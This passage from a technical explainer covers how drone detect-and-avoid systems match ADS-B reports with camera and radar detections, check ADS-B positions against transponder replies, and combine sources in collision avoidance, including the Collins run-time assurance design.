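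The position reports come from Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), in which an equipped aircraft determines its position, usually by satellite navigation, and broadcasts it at regular intervals. Many aircraft also carry a transponder, which answers radio interrogations with the aircraft's identity and altitude. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that gliders and ultralights may have no transponder, so detecting them takes radar, a camera or an infrared sensor. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) adds that an autonomous aircraft needs extra sensors to replace the pilot's lookout.

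### Deciding whether two sources report the same aircraft

A monitor can't call a report missing until it has checked whether any report it did receive belongs to the detected object. This step is called association, and *Stone Soup* (2025) describes it as a key challenge in tracking several aircraft at once. It is easy when both sources supply an identity code. A camera detection has no such code, so the monitor has to compare positions:

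1. It predicts where the ADS-B track should be at the moment the camera took the image.
2. It computes the difference between the prediction and the detection, weighted by the uncertainty of both.
3. It accepts the pair as a match if the weighted distance falls inside a limit called the gate.

For a bearing difference Δb and a range difference Δr with independent errors, the weighted distance D (the Mahalanobis distance) is given by

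D² = Δb²/σ_b² + Δr²/σ_r²

Each σ combines the standard deviations of the two sources. If the errors are normally distributed, D² exceeds 9.2 for only 1% of correct pairs, so 9.2 is a reasonable gate.

In this invented example, the camera network reports an aircraft at a bearing of 10.0° and a range of 2,000 m. The last ADS-B report is one second old and gives a bearing of 11.9° and a range of 3,100 m. The aircraft is crossing at 60 m/s, which changes its bearing by 1.1° in one second, so its predicted bearing is now 10.8°. The bearings differ by only 0.8°, but the ranges differ by 1,100 m.

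The camera's distance estimate is the weak point. Fiorio, Galatolo and Di Rito (2025) note in *Development and Experimental Validation of a Sense-and-Avoid System for a Mini-UAV* that a single camera can't measure distance directly. If the network estimates distance from apparent size and assumes a wingspan of 11 m, an aircraft with a 17 m wingspan at 3,100 m appears to be at 2,000 m.

Let the standard deviations be 1° for the camera's bearing, and 0.5° and 50 m for ADS-B. The result then depends on the accuracy the designer assumes for the camera's range:

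| Assumed standard deviation of camera range | Bearing term | Range term | D² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | Match |
| 200 m | 0.5 | 28.5 | 29.0 | No match |

With the overconfident value of 200 m, the monitor treats one aircraft as two and reports a nonexistent aircraft without ADS-B at 2 km.

The wide gate can also match a detection with the wrong aircraft. With a standard deviation of 600 m, the detection matches any ADS-B aircraft near that bearing at a range between about 200 m and 3.8 km. Suppose the camera is right, and a glider without a transmitter is 2 km away, roughly in line with the equipped aircraft at 3.1 km. If the camera misses the equipped aircraft, the monitor matches the glider with that aircraft's report, and the glider disappears from the traffic picture.

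Adding the elevation angle helps if the two aircraft are at different heights. An aircraft 3.1 km away and 500 m above the camera appears about 9° higher than one level with the camera. If the two aircraft are almost exactly in line with the camera, radar can separate them by range.

### What a missing report means

Even if the association is perfect, the meaning of a missing report depends on the local traffic. Suppose 80% of the camera's detections are real aircraft and the monitor receives a report from every equipped aircraft. The table shows the probability that a detection without a matching report is real.

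| Share of aircraft with ADS-B | Probability that the unmatched detection is real |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 50% | 67% |

Near a gliding club, a missing ADS-B report is only weak evidence that the camera is wrong. In airspace where nearly all aircraft carry ADS-B, a missing report makes a false detection much more likely, but a 4% chance of a real aircraft is still too high to ignore if the object is on a collision course.

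Some systems use different sensors depending on the airspace. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* describes one configuration that relies on ADS-B where other aircraft are equipped with it, and another that adds onboard radar.

### Cameras and radars in flight tests

A detection also has to come early enough for the drone to avoid a collision. Fiorio and colleagues calculate the detection range a small drone needs to avoid a head-on collision by turning. They assume a turn radius of 100 m, a required miss distance of 500 feet (152 m) and a delay of five seconds between detection and manoeuvre. If both aircraft fly at 28 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 280 m during the delay, and the turn takes about 350 m more, so the researchers consider a detection range of 700 m satisfactory.

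*Research Results and Perspectives on Non-Cooperative Sensing for Safe UAM Operations* (Vitiello, Causa and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which a camera network on one small drone tracked another out to about 420 m, where the target covered only a few pixels. At the speeds above, 420 m leaves 7.5 seconds, and the five-second delay would use up most of that time. A larger aircraft would be visible from farther away.

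The same network also produced a lasting false track from part of a power line, even though the software required a minimum confidence score, ignored everything below the horizon and confirmed a track only after repeated detections. Requiring repeated detections removes brief errors, but the power line was in every image. Vitiello and colleagues report a detection range but not how often the network missed the drone or how many false tracks it produced. A designer would need those error rates to set a rule for unmatched detections.

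Their ground-based radar complemented the camera. Its range error was about 3 m, but its angular errors were 1° to 2°, compared with about 1° or less for the camera. The radar's software discards echoes from objects that aren't moving towards or away from the radar, so it should filter out echoes from a power line. A radar on an aircraft would have to subtract the aircraft's own motion first.

Fasano, Accardo and colleagues (2015), in *Radar/electro-optical data fusion for non-cooperative UAS sense and avoid*, flew a system that combined radar and camera data on a very light aircraft. Compared with radar alone, the combination predicted collisions significantly better, mostly because it measured the rate at which the other aircraft's direction changed more accurately. That rate matters because two aircraft on a collision course at constant velocity see each other at a constant angle. If the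 range is R, the relative speed is V and the angle changes at a rate ω (in radians per second), they will miss each other by

d = R²ω/V

At a range of 2 km and a relative speed of 100 m/s, an error of 0.2° per second in ω changes the predicted miss distance by 140 m. That could make a safe pass look like a collision, or hide a real one. Fasano and colleagues also found that combining the sensors depends on aligning them accurately. A misaligned camera would shift every bearing and could push correct pairs outside the gate.

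Ellis and Jennings (2024), in *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023*, compared one camera system and two radar systems on the same helicopter, without combining them. Over 80 test points, the systems first detected the other aircraft 20 to 40 seconds before the closest approach on average. The average detection ranges were close to the manufacturers' specifications but varied greatly between encounters. Ellis and Jennings consider the detection times low if a person has to make the decision. Such times also leave a monitor little time to wait for a second source to confirm the detection.

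### Checking an ADS-B position with a transponder reply

An ADS-B report can be wrong too, because the position comes from the other aircraft's navigation system. According to Katz and colleagues, a collision avoidance system can use ADS-B only after validating it by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is mandatory on larger airliners, tracks other aircraft through these interrogations. Its successor, ACAS X, can also use ADS-B and other sensors.

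The system sends an interrogation and measures the time *t* until the reply arrives. After subtracting the transponder's fixed delay t₀, it gets the range from the speed of light *c*:

R = c(t − t₀)/2

A remaining time of 66.7 microseconds means the other aircraft is 10.0 km away. If the ADS-B position is 13 km away, the report fails the check. If the two ranges agree, the system can rely mostly on the broadcasts and interrogate much less often, which reduces the load on a radio channel that air traffic control also uses.

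The check relies little on satellite navigation. Suppose two aircraft are 10 km apart and a spoofer gives both their receivers the same false position. ADS-B then places them at almost the same point, but the reply still shows the 10 km between them.

A range check is much less sensitive to sideways errors. If the reported position is 1 km to the side of an aircraft 10 km away, the range is off by only about 50 m. With an illustrative tolerance of 200 m, the report would pass until the aircraft was about 2.4 km away. The direction of the reply provides another check, but Katz and colleagues explain that it is hard to estimate and its errors persist over time, so averaging doesn't remove them.

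A missing reply to a transponder interrogation does not show whether an aircraft is real. A false aircraft that exists only as an ADS-B broadcast never replies, but neither does a real light aircraft with a portable ADS-B transmitter and no transponder. An attacker could also transmit false replies. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) notes that neither TCAS nor ACAS X can authenticate the signals on these channels.

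ACAS X matches tracks from several sources by identity, or by distance if there is no identity, then uses the best source for each aircraft. The Collins taxi monitors also select a single source.

Flight tests show how much this depends on track quality. In 2025 Reliable Robotics, a company developing remotely piloted aircraft, reported to the FAA on 56 encounters near Hollister, California. Its Cessna Caravan carried ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X, and received tracks from transponder interrogation and ground radars, with no camera. The system provided appropriate guidance in 67.7% of the encounters considered, and the guidance came too late in 25.8% of those that required action. These percentages correspond to 21 and 8 out of 31, so they are rough estimates.

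The company suspects the transponder tracks were at fault. In most encounters, they had range errors of thousands of feet, and in many the engineers could match only a short track, or none, to the other aircraft. The radar also lost aircraft for unknown reasons, even when they were well within its coverage. A range error of 3,000 feet (about 900 m) would make a correct ADS-B position fail any useful check. These sensors were prototypes, and the results don't apply to the TCAS equipment on airliners, but they show that poor tracking, as well as missing equipment, can cause a missing match.

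### The Collins collision-avoidance design

For the second phase of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, Collins Aerospace applied run-time assurance to collision avoidance. Cofer describes a neural network that uses the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft, not images, to plan an avoidance manoeuvre as five waypoints. The other aircraft's data comes from ADS-B.

A conventional program, the baseline avoidance function, plans a manoeuvre for the same encounter. A track monitor watches the two aircraft and may also check both plans, and a contingency manager decides what the aircraft should do. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gives a more detailed version for the demonstration, which used a test aircraft and a second aircraft as the intruder:

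1. An alert starts both planners.
2. The monitor predicts the intruder's path from its ADS-B position.
3. It predicts the test aircraft's path under each plan.
4. It assesses whether each plan keeps the aircraft far enough apart.
5. A selector chooses the network's plan or the baseline plan, and a switch passes it on.

For example, if the required miss distance were 600 m, and the network's plan would achieve 400 m and the baseline plan 900 m, the selector should choose the baseline plan. Cofer doesn't explain what happens if neither plan would achieve the required distance.

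The assessment depends on how the intruder behaves. If an intruder flying at 60 m/s starts turning at 3° per second, it is about 600 m from its predicted straight path after 20 seconds. The Collins goal therefore guarantees separation only under stated assumptions about traffic.

The demonstration included encounters from different directions, a moving storm cell and, as in the taxi tests, a deliberately defective network. Cofer lists no test with a false ADS-B position. A false position would mislead the network, the baseline function and the monitor together, and an aircraft without ADS-B would not trigger any of them. To cover both cases, the design would need radar or a camera, or at least a transponder check, before the tracks reach the planners.

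Working with tracks makes the network easier to analyse. Researchers from the project used Marabou, a tool that checks whether a property of a network holds over a whole range of inputs. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. They also found that it doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. Cofer expects networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs to be certifiable up to the highest assurance level, but not yet networks that read images.

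### Requiring agreement or accepting either source

A system with a camera and an ADS-B receiver can warn either only when both report an aircraft or whenever at least one does. Adding radar as a third source allows majority voting, which airliners use for their sensors. But voting assumes that every working sensor should detect the aircraft, and a working ADS-B receiver cannot detect a glider without a transmitter.

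The next table uses invented rates. The camera detects 90% of aircraft in time, radar detects 85%, and 80% of aircraft broadcast ADS-B, which the receiver always picks up. The table also assumes that camera and radar misses are independent.

| Rule | Equipped aircraft detected | Unequipped aircraft detected | All aircraft missed | Camera's false tracks that cause a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
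| Camera and ADS-B | 90% | 0% | 28% | Almost none |
| Camera or ADS-B | 100% | 90% | 2% | All |
| Two of camera, radar and ADS-B | 98.5% | 76.5% | 5.9% | Those that radar also reports |

Requiring the camera and ADS-B to agree filters out the power line, but it also filters out every aircraft without ADS-B, which is the traffic the camera is meant to find. Accepting a track from either source keeps most of these aircraft, but it also keeps every false track. The rule that uses radar is a compromise between the two. It can still fail, because a bird can appear on both radar and camera, and a small glider can be hard for both to detect.

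Agreement rules have other uses, such as removing false camera detections before people label the images. *TartanAviation* (2024), a dataset recorded at airports, keeps a detection only if an ADS-B position falls within 100 pixels of it in the image. This rule would also remove a correct detection of an aircraft without ADS-B, and if that aircraft then stayed unlabelled, a network trained on the data could learn to treat it as background.

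*Radar/Visual Fusion With Fuse-Before-Track Strategy* (Vitiello, Causa and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses camera detections to help remove unwanted radar echoes. In tests with sensors on the ground and a small drone, the average error in the predicted miss distance was about 10 m in most encounters once the closest approach was less than 50 seconds away. But if such a system discarded every radar echo without a matching camera detection, it would also discard echoes from an aircraft hidden from the camera by haze.

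Failing to detect an aircraft can lead to a mid-air collision. A false warning is usually far less serious, but it can distract the crew or cause a manoeuvre towards other traffic. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS has produced many nuisance alerts in busy airspace, and that such alerts can make pilots distrust the system. A pilot who ignores a correct warning because of earlier false ones is in as much danger as if the system had missed the aircraft.

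If *p* is the probability that the detected object is a real aircraft on a collision course, a response is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should respond when *p* exceeds about 0.1%. That favours accepting a report from either source, but the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. At 60 m/s, a 5° change of heading 40 seconds before the closest approach moves the aircraft about 210 m sideways. With ten seconds left, the same displacement takes a turn of about 20°, even ignoring the time needed to roll into it.

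A camera detection without an ADS-B match should therefore prompt an early, mild response. TCAS and ACAS X already separate a traffic alert, which shows the pilot where to look, from an advisory to climb or descend. The unmatched detection could trigger the alert and a radar search in that direction. If the object stays at a constant angle and grows in the image, the aircraft should manoeuvre even without confirmation from another source, because waiting for a report from an aircraft without a transmitter would use up the time left to avoid it.
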